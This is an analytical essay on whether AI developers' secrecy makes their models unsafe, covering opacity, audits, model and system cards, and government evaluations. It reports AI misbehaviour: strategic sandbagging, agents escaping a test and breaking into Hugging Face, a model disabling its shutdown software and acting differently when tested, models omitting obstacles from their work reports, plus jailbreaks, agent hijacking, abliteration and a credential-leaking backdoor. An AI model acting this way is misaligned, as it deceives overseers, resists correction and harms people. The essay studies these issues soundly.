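# Is a secretive AI developer an unsafe one? Secrecy, disclosure and the verification of safety claims

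## What secrecy, opacity and safety each mean

AI developers, the companies and groups that train AI models and decide on their release, often don't disclose what data went into a leading model, how they tested it or what the tests found. Critics tend to treat this secrecy as a form of danger. Developers reply that they have trade secrets to protect and that some details would help criminals. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because people use "secret", "opaque" and "unsafe" as if they meant nearly the same thing.

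A company might release a chatbot and publish nothing about how it trained the underlying model. Outsiders can see that the information is missing, but they can't tell from that alone how dangerous the model is. The company could be hiding a list of pirated books, a training technique that rivals would copy within a month, or a test in which the model gave good advice on growing a pathogen. Or the engineers may have been busy and nobody wrote anything up.

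### What there is to withhold

A modern chatbot runs on a neural network, a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets them by running training data through the network and adjusting the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. The training data is an immense collection of examples that the developer gathers, mostly from the internet. A second round, called post-training, steers the network towards the answers the developer wants, for instance by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes the weights as capturing what a model has learned, which is why anyone who has them can reuse, modify or adapt the model.

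Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers, so customers can only send questions and read the replies. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that people often call such models "open source" even though most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. So the company in the example could publish all of its model's weights without telling anyone how it trained the model.

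An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it may cover dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. Developers usually report some of the results in a system card, a published account of a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. An older and often shorter form is the model card. A few developers also write risk reports, which argue that the risk from their models is acceptable and set out the evidence. The amount of detail in these documents varies between developers, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely covers the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or held back bad results.

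### Secrecy always has an audience

In extracts collected in Lee's *Bok*, the philosopher Sissela Bok says that to keep a secret from someone is intentionally "to block information about it or evidence of it from reaching that person". By this definition, an AI developer keeping a secret must both have the information and deliberately withhold it. A developer that tests its model for help with bioweapons and buries the result is keeping a secret. If it never ran the test, it has no result to hide, however alarming the omission may be, but outsiders can't tell the two cases apart.

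*Secrets and Privacy* (Dentith 2023), a philosophical essay, treats secrecy as a three-place predicate: a keeper S keeps a set of propositions P secret from a set of individuals I. Everyday speech usually leaves out I. "The training data is secret," for example, names a P and implies an S, but doesn't specify who is kept from knowing. A single developer could give a regulator the full list of its datasets, show a hospital how the model scores on medical questions, let an auditor (an outside body that checks a developer's claims or practices) read both, and tell its rivals and the public nothing. Whether that developer is secretive depends on which of these five audiences is meant.

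How much a gap in disclosure matters also depends on the audience. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) base what companies ought to publish on the decisions readers have to make. Investors decide where to put capital, governments need to know about effects on society and the economy, and AI researchers need material for safety and security strategies. They think a table of benchmark scores may help researchers but is unlikely to mean much to investors. Withholding that table would therefore matter little to investors but could matter a lot to researchers.

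Lawyers have already encountered the problem of calling information secret without specifying from whom. Trade secret law protects a business against misappropriation, so it mainly concerns secrecy from competitors. In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, Graves and Katyal (2021) argue that private actors increasingly use it for open-ended concealment, which keeps information from the public that the public ought to have. If they are right, private actors have been extending secrecy from their rivals to everyone without having to justify the extension.

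Confidential disclosure means that a developer gives information to a chosen party who may not publish it. According to Dentith, anyone who shares a secret but wants to keep it from the wider population has to bind the recipient to secrecy too. Brundage and colleagues sketch how this could work for AI. A few members of an audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would then get the full audit report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. In Dentith's terms, the set I gets smaller but doesn't become empty, because the public still doesn't have the details. The public may learn, however, that somebody competent has looked at them.

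Secrets also differ in whether outsiders know they exist. *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen's law article about government, calls a secret shallow when members of the public know that officials are denying them a particular item, and deep when a small group conceals even the fact that it is concealing something. The chatbot company's training methods are a shallow secret. A powerful model that a developer used only internally, without outsiders knowing it existed, would be a deep one. The difference matters because outsiders can draw inferences about a secret only if they know it exists. Dentith notes that people who do know can sometimes work out the secret's likely shape without learning its content.

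Secrecy is not wrong by definition. Bok holds that every lie needs a justification but that not every secret does. Dentith grants that people tend to suspect a secret-keeper of hiding something harmful, but also lists more ordinary motives. Jurors keep quiet because the job demands it, and stonemasons once guarded their methods to keep competitors out. Information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information, give AI developers another reason for secrecy. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers already withhold details of how attackers might use their models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

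### Opacity is what remains after full access

People call AI systems "black boxes" for at least two unrelated reasons: the owner won't let anyone look inside, or people look inside and can't understand what they see.

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, pulled these apart. Her subject was the software that sorts and ranks people and messages, such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines, and she distinguished three forms of opacity:

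- intentional secrecy on the part of a company or state;
- technical illiteracy, the gap between people who can read code and people who can't;
- an opacity that comes from the nature of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they work.

Separating the three forms of opacity is useful because they call for different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts this point from her and extends her scheme to AI governance. Disclosure addresses the first form, and training or hiring an expert addresses the second. Neither helps much with the third, because even an expert with access to all the files can't make sense of them.

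Suppose the chatbot company publishes everything, including its weights, data, code and test results. This completely removes Burrell's first form of opacity but leaves the third. Tse and colleagues note that researchers with the weights can audit a model for bugs and biases and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims, and that some research into how models work internally is impossible without direct access to the weights. But the weights are an enormous list of unlabelled numbers, with no line such as "refuses to help with poisons" that someone could check or correct. The company's own engineers start from the same list, and Brundage and colleagues count developers' limited understanding of their own systems among the reasons internal testing falls short.

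A system can also be secret without being opaque. For example, a bank might score loan applicants by adding points for income and subtracting points for missed payments, but never show them the formula. A schoolchild could understand the formula if the bank disclosed it.

Burrell's first form of opacity is simply secrecy, so it is clearer to reserve the word "opacity" for systems that people cannot understand even with full access to them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses that opacity depends on the user as well as the system. Some systems are understandable in principle but not in practice, because a person could follow any single connection but not all of them. Machine learning adds opacity in principle, since the system forms its own model of the patterns in the data. Better tools and more patience might overcome opacity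 in practice, but it is less clear what would remove opacity in principle.

Strategic behaviour by the AI system may be a further source of opacity, one that Burrell had no reason to consider in 2016. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* lists it, and Brundage and colleagues expect more capable models to be more likely to score low on tests strategically. If a model did this, its developer could publish every result in good faith and the results would still mislead.

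Some of what the outsider in the example doesn't know is therefore not a secret, because the company doesn't know it either. The company has data and test results that it can withhold, but it doesn't have an explanation of the model's behaviour.

### Safety, and knowing about safety

Safety, for an AI system, means a low enough probability and severity of harm in the conditions in which people use it. Somebody has to choose the threshold for "low enough". Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The conditions of use matter because a model that drafts advertising copy for an editor to review poses a different risk when it suggests drug doses in a clinic and nobody checks them. Tse and colleagues therefore estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from the model's capabilities, the environment in which it runs, who might misuse it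 and how well society could absorb the damage. Only the first of these describes the model itself. Like "Is it secret?", the question "Is this model safe?" is incomplete, because it leaves out the conditions of use and the threshold for acceptable harm.

The definition of safety covers the system and its surroundings, not what anybody knows about them. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a claim about safety is true. Because assurance depends on a person's evidence, two people can have very different amounts of it about the same system at the same time. An engineer who ran the evaluations may have plenty, while a customer who has read the sales page has next to none.

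Assurance comes in degrees, and Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, which nobody can yet carry out, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The degree of assurance also depends on the auditor's access, which can range from sending the model questions to inspecting its internals. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

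### Four claims that run together

With the terms apart, the complaint that a secretive AI developer is an unsafe one turns out to contain at least four different claims.

1. **Identity.** An AI system is unsafe by virtue of the fact that its developer withholds information about it from outsiders.
2. **Evidence.** Among otherwise similar systems, those whose developers withhold more are more likely to be dangerous.
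3. **Cause.** When a developer withholds information about a system, harm becomes more probable or more severe than if the same developer had disclosed it.
4. **Burden of proof.** Nobody should treat an AI system as safe until people outside the developer are able to check that it is.

Someone who holds the identity claim would conclude that the silent chatbot company's system is unsafe from its secrecy alone. A single system that is both secret and safe would refute this view, but not the other three.

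The evidence claim is that systems are dangerous more often when their developers withhold information about them. If D stands for "the system is dangerous" and W for "the developer withholds information about it", the claim is that P(D | W) is greater than P(D | not W), where P(D | W) is the probability of D given W. An outsider who accepts the claim should raise their estimate of the danger when a developer withholds information, though perhaps only slightly. The claim would hold even if withholding itself hurt no one, as long as developers with bad test results were more inclined to keep quiet.

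The causal claim compares what happens when a developer is secretive with what would have happened if the same developer had been open. A clinic might have used the chatbot differently if it had known about a flaw that the company kept back, or an outside researcher might have found the flaw first. Secrecy could do this damage even if careful and careless developers were equally secretive, in which case an outsider couldn't tell from a company's secrecy which kind it was.

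The claim about the burden of proof is a rule of conduct, so people can accept it even if they believe that most secret systems are fine. They would decline to rely on the chatbot because no independent party has been able to check it. The rule's weakness is that "people outside the developer" is ambiguous. If it means the general public, confidential disclosure to an auditor can never satisfy the rule, but if it means any competent and independent party, a company could satisfy the rule without ever making its training data public.

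## Whether a secret system can be safe and an open one unsafe

The identity claim is the boldest of the four and the easiest to test, because a single system that is both secret and safe would refute it.

### Two copies of one model

Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, offer the same chatbot, with the same weights and filters, to customers who ask similar questions. Birch has just published its training data, its test results and a description of its filters, but nobody has read them yet. Ash publishes nothing. The two chatbots are equally likely to hurt someone, because they differ only in what their developers have disclosed.

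The two chatbots must be equally likely to do harm. A chatbot's expected harm, R, is the sum, over all the ways it could do harm, of each one's probability times its severity. The weights, the safeguards and the conditions of use determine R, and these are the same for both companies, so R(Ash) = R(Birch). If R is below the threshold for acceptable harm, wherever that is set, both chatbots are safe, and Ash's is a secret system that is safe, which the identity claim rules out. If R is above the threshold, both are unsafe, and Birch's is an open system that is unsafe, so publishing everything isn't enough to make a system safe.

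Microsoft and NVIDIA apply similar reasoning to model weights in a joint paper quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk," they write, because risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion. They were among more than 70 companies that urged policymakers in July not to prohibit open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

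A defender of the identity claim could define "safe" so that a system counts as safe only if outsiders know that it is. But this turns safety into assurance, and it implies that a bridge could become unsafe because the town council lost its drawings. Losing the drawings doesn't weaken the bridge. The engineers may have good reason to close it until somebody inspects it, but only because they don't know how strong it is.

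A more serious objection is that the two companies won't stay identical for long. A researcher might read Birch's test results and spot a type of question that gets past the filters. Birch would then fix the problem, while Ash would never hear of it. Or a criminal might read the description of the filters and work out how to get round them, making Birch's chatbot the more dangerous one. In either case, R(Ash) and R(Birch) would then differ because Birch published.

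This is true, but it supports the causal claim. Publication changed R only because someone read the documents and acted on them, and it can raise or lower R depending on who reads them first. Neither would be possible if secrecy and unsafety were the same thing, just as smoking couldn't cause lung cancer if the two were the same.

The identity claim is probably closest to being right if outside scrutiny counts as a safeguard, as a filter does, because then Ash and Birch never had the same safeguards. Even so, a system that lacks one safeguard isn't automatically unsafe. How much the missing scrutiny matters depends on what the model can do and what other protections there are. An inspector under a nondisclosure agreement could also supply some of that scrutiny while Ash stayed secret from everyone else.

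### Four cases

Real systems are harder to classify than Ash and Birch because "open" can refer to either a model's weights or the information published about it. A developer can release a model's weights but say little about its tests, or publish long reports about a model but keep its weights private.

| System | What the public can see | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| A bakery chain's sales forecasting model | Nothing | Low, because errors only waste bread or empty a shelf |
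| An agent that breaks out of a test at a developer that tells nobody | Nothing | High, because the agent can attack other companies' computers |
| Open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K3 | The weights and some documentation | Varies with ability, but users can remove the safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra | Long reports, but not the weights | Severe cyber abilities, which the developers try to contain |

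A bakery chain might use its model to forecast how many loaves each shop will sell, and refuse to tell anyone how the model works. The model produces a number and a manager reads it. Outsiders can judge the risk to be low without trusting the chain, because the way people use the number limits the harm. They would have to reassess the risk if the chain let the same model control the ovens.

Real examples of systems that are both secret and dangerous are hard to give, because outsiders usually learn of one only when the secrecy ends. But a recent incident suggests what one could look like. In 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, asks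 whether a Chinese developer would have done the same, since many of them withhold details of their internal safety tests and Chinese rules, like American ones, don't require public disclosure. If a developer had the same accident and kept quiet, its agents would have been as dangerous as OpenAI's during the break-in, and its silence would have mattered afterwards, when the victim was trying to work out what had happened.

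DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is much more open. It releases its models' weights and has described some of its training data. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it trained its base V3 model on ordinary web pages and e-books. But no one can tell from this description how well the models resist misuse.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested this by comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request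 so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. CAISI also tried to hijack agents by giving them malicious instructions unrelated to their tasks. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

These results are bad, but they don't show that openness made the models dangerous. The testers got their answers by prompting the models, and a closed copy of R1-0528 with no extra filters would have given the same ones. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, also has public weights. The evaluation had a political side too, since the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as showing that "American AI dominates".

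Public weights also let users remove a model's safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why this matters even for an open-weight model that did much better in testing. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even under a public jailbreak, and no publicly available hijacking attack worked on it. Just Security, a site on law and national security, calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak", a description that fits DeepSeek better than GLM-5.2. But CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards however robust they are. One method is abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the ten tasks testers gave it in developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, when the tasks had no overtly malicious framing. Its developer,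 Z.ai, released the weights but had reported no results of its own on cyber abilities, hijacking or safeguards.

It is less clear how DeepSeek's own models have changed. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of a later model, V4 Pro, covered capability and cost but not safeguards. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of the newer V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. When warned of imminent shutdown, it still disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests, but in 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

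CAISI's most recent evaluation of an open-weight system, from July 2026, covers Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so a real company might well be harder to break into. Still, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

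The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, so in raw ability they were more dangerous than Kimi K3. But the testers had switched off system-level safeguards that stay on in the public versions of the closed models, and nobody can make users of an open-weight model keep such safeguards on. Comparing the real risks would require weighing the closed models' greater ability against the weaker control over the open one, which these scores don't account for.

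Some open-weight models may add little danger. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes an attempt to make gpt-oss as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could get out of it. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI ran this test itself, so it deserves less weight than an independent one.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have closed weights and extensive documentation, and their own developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, reported that they had severe cyber capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, which is above "High". CAISI has figures from a benchmark that measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With system-level safeguards off, Mythos Preview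 scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Documenting a model doesn't reduce such capabilities, but they don't by themselves establish that the model is unsafe in use, since its developer can restrict who gets access and filter what the model does.

### Unsafe, or not shown to be safe

None of these cases disproves the claim about the burden of proof, which can be true even if the bakery's model and many other secret systems are harmless. Several industries already follow a similar rule on the burden of proof.

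Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company that wants to sell a new drug has to send its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA must refuse approval if the tests show that the drug is unsafe or if they fail to show that it is safe. A safe drug can therefore stay off the market because the company ran too few trials.

The manufacturer of a new airliner has to show that the design meets an aviation authority's standards before an airline can carry passengers in it. For failures that would destroy the aircraft, engineers usually aim for a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. British offshore oil platforms need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular installation is safe enough to operate in its setting. Britain introduced this rule after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in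 1988.

The reasoning behind these rules carries over to AI fairly well. A developer has evidence about its model or can produce it, while the people at risk usually have no way to get it. The developer also earns the profits from a release, while other people bear much of the harm. If a regulator had to prove danger before acting, a developer could delay the regulator by not running tests, whereas a developer that has to prove safety delays only its own release by skipping them.

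These rules rely on distinctions that public argument often loses:

- A system is **unsafe** if the probability and severity of harm are too high, whether or not anyone knows it.
- It is **shown to be unsafe** if good evidence establishes this.
- It is **not shown to be safe** if nobody has good enough evidence that the risk is acceptable.

A system that has been shown to be unsafe is unsafe, and nobody can have shown an unsafe system to be safe, though they may think they have. But a system can be unsafe before anyone has shown that it is, and one that hasn't been shown to be safe isn't necessarily unsafe. For example, a new model has not been shown to be safe on the day its training ends, but it may be harmless.

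CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek found particular weaknesses in three of the company's models. Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", which is a broader claim than the evaluation supports. People can also read too much into good test results by treating them as proof of safety. Fangcun warned against reading its own results this way, because DeepSeek's model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested and might behave differently in normal use.

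Critics of secrecy sometimes combine several complaints. Revanur, founder of the youth movement Encode Justice, wrote *We Must Put an End to AI's Culture of Secrecy* (2024) after news that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their equity unless they agreed never to criticise the company. She objects that developers had reportedly not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their latest models before release, which is a complaint about the burden of proof. She also writes of "gambling with the safety of my generation". A gamble can be reckless even if nothing goes wrong, so this could be the same complaint, but many readers will take it to mean that the models are dangerous. Her evidence for catastrophe concerns what advanced AI might do, such as advising a terrorist on a bioweapon.

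Revanur's other complaint is that a few powerful men are shaping everyone's future "without the rest of us having a say". This is about who has the right to decide, so it would still apply even if every model were harmless and an auditor had certified it.

The burden-of-proof rule also has drawbacks. A drug is meant for a particular disease, group of patients and dose, so the company and the FDA can agree on what a successful trial would look like. People use a general chatbot for almost anything, and it has no accepted safety standard comparable to aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If no developer could meet the standard, the rule would amount to a ban, which would prevent the harms of bad systems but also deny people the benefits of good ones. Supporters can reply that the standard should depend on the stakes, so that it covers autonomous hacking agents but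 exempts software that makes forecasts for a bakery. The two sides would then mostly disagree about how strict to be, and a developer's secrecy would matter only where it prevented others from checking that the system met the standard.

### Who has to see the proof

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the burden-of-proof claim without inferring that a secretive developer is dangerous. It argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". This leaves open who should verify the evidence. Critics of secrecy often want the public to be able to, but the industries they could cite as models don't require that. The FDA, for example, sees details of how drugs are manufactured but withholds them from the public as trade secrets. Patients can read a drug's label, but they rely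 on the FDA's competence for much of the rest. By the same logic, Ash could meet its burden of proof by opening its files to a competent auditor, without publishing them.

This works only if the auditor is independent, has enough access and can refuse approval. Boeing's 737 MAX included software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the agency about the software. The agency certified the aircraft, and two of them crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

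AI has a version of this problem, though Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates it by saying that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers, and Fangcun used public access and took no money from DeepSeek. But independent public testing may be getting scarcer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The article contrasts this with car safety, where a government agency crash-tests cars and publishes the data. If an auditor publishes nothing, not even a verdict, the audit gives people outside the government no added assurance.

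### Openness and trustworthiness

Publishing more wouldn't necessarily make a developer more trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this argument about public institutions in *Trust and Transparency* (2002), one of her Reith Lectures for the BBC. She accepts that transparency "certainly destroys secrecy" but doubts that it limits deception, which is what undermines trust. Transparency can even give people more ways to mislead the public, who have to find the trustworthy claims among a great many others. She advises reducing lies and deception rather than secrecy.

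A developer can give readers a false picture without lying. DeepSeek's technical report compared V4 Pro with American models on benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, and V4 Pro looked about as capable as two-month-old models. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and placed V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Every number in DeepSeek's report may be correct. These benchmarks measured ability, but a developer could choose its safety tests in the same way.

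The example also points to a limit of O'Neill's argument, because secrecy can protect a misleading claim. CAISI could check DeepSeek's flattering comparison because it could run the model itself. If DeepSeek had published the same report but let nobody use the model, the comparison would have been much harder to challenge. So giving access to someone who can test a claim may do more to counter deception than another document from the developer.

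*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), lists ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. For example, people can see the parts of a system without understanding what it does. An organisation can also release so much material that the important part gets lost. Exposure may change little if the people who notice a problem have no power to make anyone fix it. Ananny and Crawford therefore want investigators to examine the people and institutions around the software as well as the software itself.

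An open-weight model can hide a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. In an experiment, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery put one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the altered model handed over a project's credentials when triggered. Someone who downloaded such a copy would have all of its weights, but the researchers told users, in a comment quoted by Help Net Security, that "almost nothing you run today would notice". Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check by cryptographic signature that a file matches the one the developer published. This would expose a copy that somebody altered after publication, but not a backdoor that the developer had put there itself.

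## Which disclosures bear on safety, and which are made

A disclosure bears on safety if some particular reader could use it to detect, prevent or prepare for a harm. The reader might be a hospital choosing a chatbot, a regulator, or another developer whose model has the same flaw. One way to test this is to ask whether the reader would act differently if the disclosure contained bad news instead of good. A hospital that learns that a model gets one drug dose in fifty wrong will have a pharmacist check every dose, and might check far fewer if the rate were one in a million. But a figure for how much water the developer's data centre uses, whether high or low, would not change how the hospital treats its patients.

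Almost any disclosure can be linked to safety. Water use is a clue to the size of a data centre, which is a clue to how much computing power the developer has, which is a clue to what its next model might be able to do. Each step weakens the link, so relevance to safety is a matter of degree. The test also leaves open whether a developer should publish the information or give it only to the reader who needs it.

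### From model cards to risk reports

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. They wanted developers to state what a model was for and to report how well it worked for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a high error rate for one group. Gebru and other colleagues proposed a companion document for data, the datasheet, which records why and how people collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics.

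These proposals suited models that did one job, such as recognising faces. System cards usually cover a whole product, including the filters around the model, and give much more space to dangerous abilities. A risk report also lays out the developer's reasoning, so readers can dispute it as well as the numbers.

System cards can contain unflattering results that readers can act on. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages in which OpenAI reports that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A company that uses these models as agents now has a reason to check their work instead of relying on their summaries.

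### A classifier with published error rates

In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Online platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abusive images. According to Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, the classifier can recognise new images, which fingerprinting can't, and gives each image a risk score that helps human reviewers decide what to look at first. OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, with sections on the data, performance by demographic group and known limitations.

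Such cards are rare in child safety. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers, whose makers don't publish cards. Mitchell co-wrote the article, which highlights the kind of figures she and her colleagues called for in 2019. The classifier flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed abusive images tagged as Black roughly two and a half to four times as often as those in the other groups.

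A platform that knows this can lower the risk score at which an image goes to a human reviewer. This would catch more abuse, but reviewers would also see more innocent images. The platform could also run a second classifier, or have people examine a sample of the images that the first one let through. OpenAI now has a specific fault to investigate. If the card had given only an average, nobody outside the company would have known about the gap. The gap could be larger or smaller in practice, since the test images may not resemble what people upload.

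A classifier's recall is the share of abusive images it catches. Its precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive, and reviewers waste more time when precision is low. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, about 100 of them abusive, and precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. This fits OpenAI's statement that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

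Precision on one platform is a poor guide to precision on another, because it depends on how common abusive images are. If *b* is the share of uploads that are abusive, *r* the recall and *f* the share of innocent images that the classifier flags by mistake, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a hypothetical classifier has a recall of 85% and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent images. On a platform where 100 of a million uploads are abusive, it would flag 85 abusive images and about 1,000 innocent ones, for a precision of 8%. If 1,000 of the million uploads were abusive, precision would be 46%. A safety team can therefore estimate its own workload before it switches the classifier on if it has the recall and false positive rate, but not if it has only the precision from another platform.

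This makes the results from OpenAI's early partners hard to interpret. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, but that is a precision for the most confident flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a recall for one type of image. The three results don't conflict, but another company couldn't use them to predict its own.

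ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations can use the classifier only if they can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The people with access can therefore act on the error rates, but they mostly have to take the figures on trust. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so very few outsiders could repeat OpenAI's test.

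### Test results and how developers got them

Most information about AI models has a less obvious use than these error rates, and much of it serves other purposes as well.

| Information | Who could use it for safety, and how | Other goals it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, with the method | A customer deciding what to trust the model with | Comparing products |
| Overlap between training and test data | An auditor correcting misleading scores | Fair competition |
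| Training data | A tester deciding which dangerous abilities to look for | Copyright, privacy, the pay of data workers |
| What training rewarded | A company deciding whether to rely on the model's written reasoning | Research, including by rivals |
| Safeguards | A business adding protection that the model lacks | Consumer information |
| Use inside the company | A regulator looking for weak human oversight | Competition, labour policy |
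| Incidents | Victims, and developers with the same flaw | Legal liability |
| Compute and architecture | A government preparing for more capable models | Environmental policy, competition |

Test results are most useful if readers know how the developer got them. For example, if a developer reports that its model gave no dangerous answers in testing, readers need to know the number of attempts to judge how strong that evidence is. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 25 attempts, this chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 11%, or one dangerous answer in nine. With 1,000 attempts, it stays above 5% only until *p* reaches about 0.3%.

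Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's warning that small changes to a test, such as switching from multiple-choice to open questions or reordering the answer options, can change the results. The choice of measure can also mislead. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis. A model that handles a user's first message well may respond badly by the fifth, which a test with single questions would miss. Anthropic wants developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results.

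STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this sort of advice to tests of chemical and biological abilities. A developer that followed it would explain which threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how the results affected the developer's conclusions. It would also give a comparison, such as the scores of human experts. This matters a great deal, because a model that answers 60% of the questions about handling viruses correctly is more worrying if experts average 30% than if they average 95%. A developer could comply with STREAM and still have run a bad test, but readers would have a much better chance of noticing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, took up disclosure about risks more generally in a 2025 post, *What should companies share about risks from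 frontier AI models?*

It is almost impossible for outsiders to establish by themselves whether a model has already seen the questions on a test. Many tests and their answers are on the internet and can end up in the training data, a problem called train-test overlap. A model trained on them may reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Developers can look for overlap by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test, and then report the scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions separately.

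Suppose a model takes a medical test with 200 questions, 40 of which were in its training data. It gets 38 of those 40 right, but only 96 of the other 160. Its overall score is 67%, but its 60% score on the unfamiliar questions is a better guide to how it would do with a new patient. A hospital that saw only the overall score would trust the model too much.

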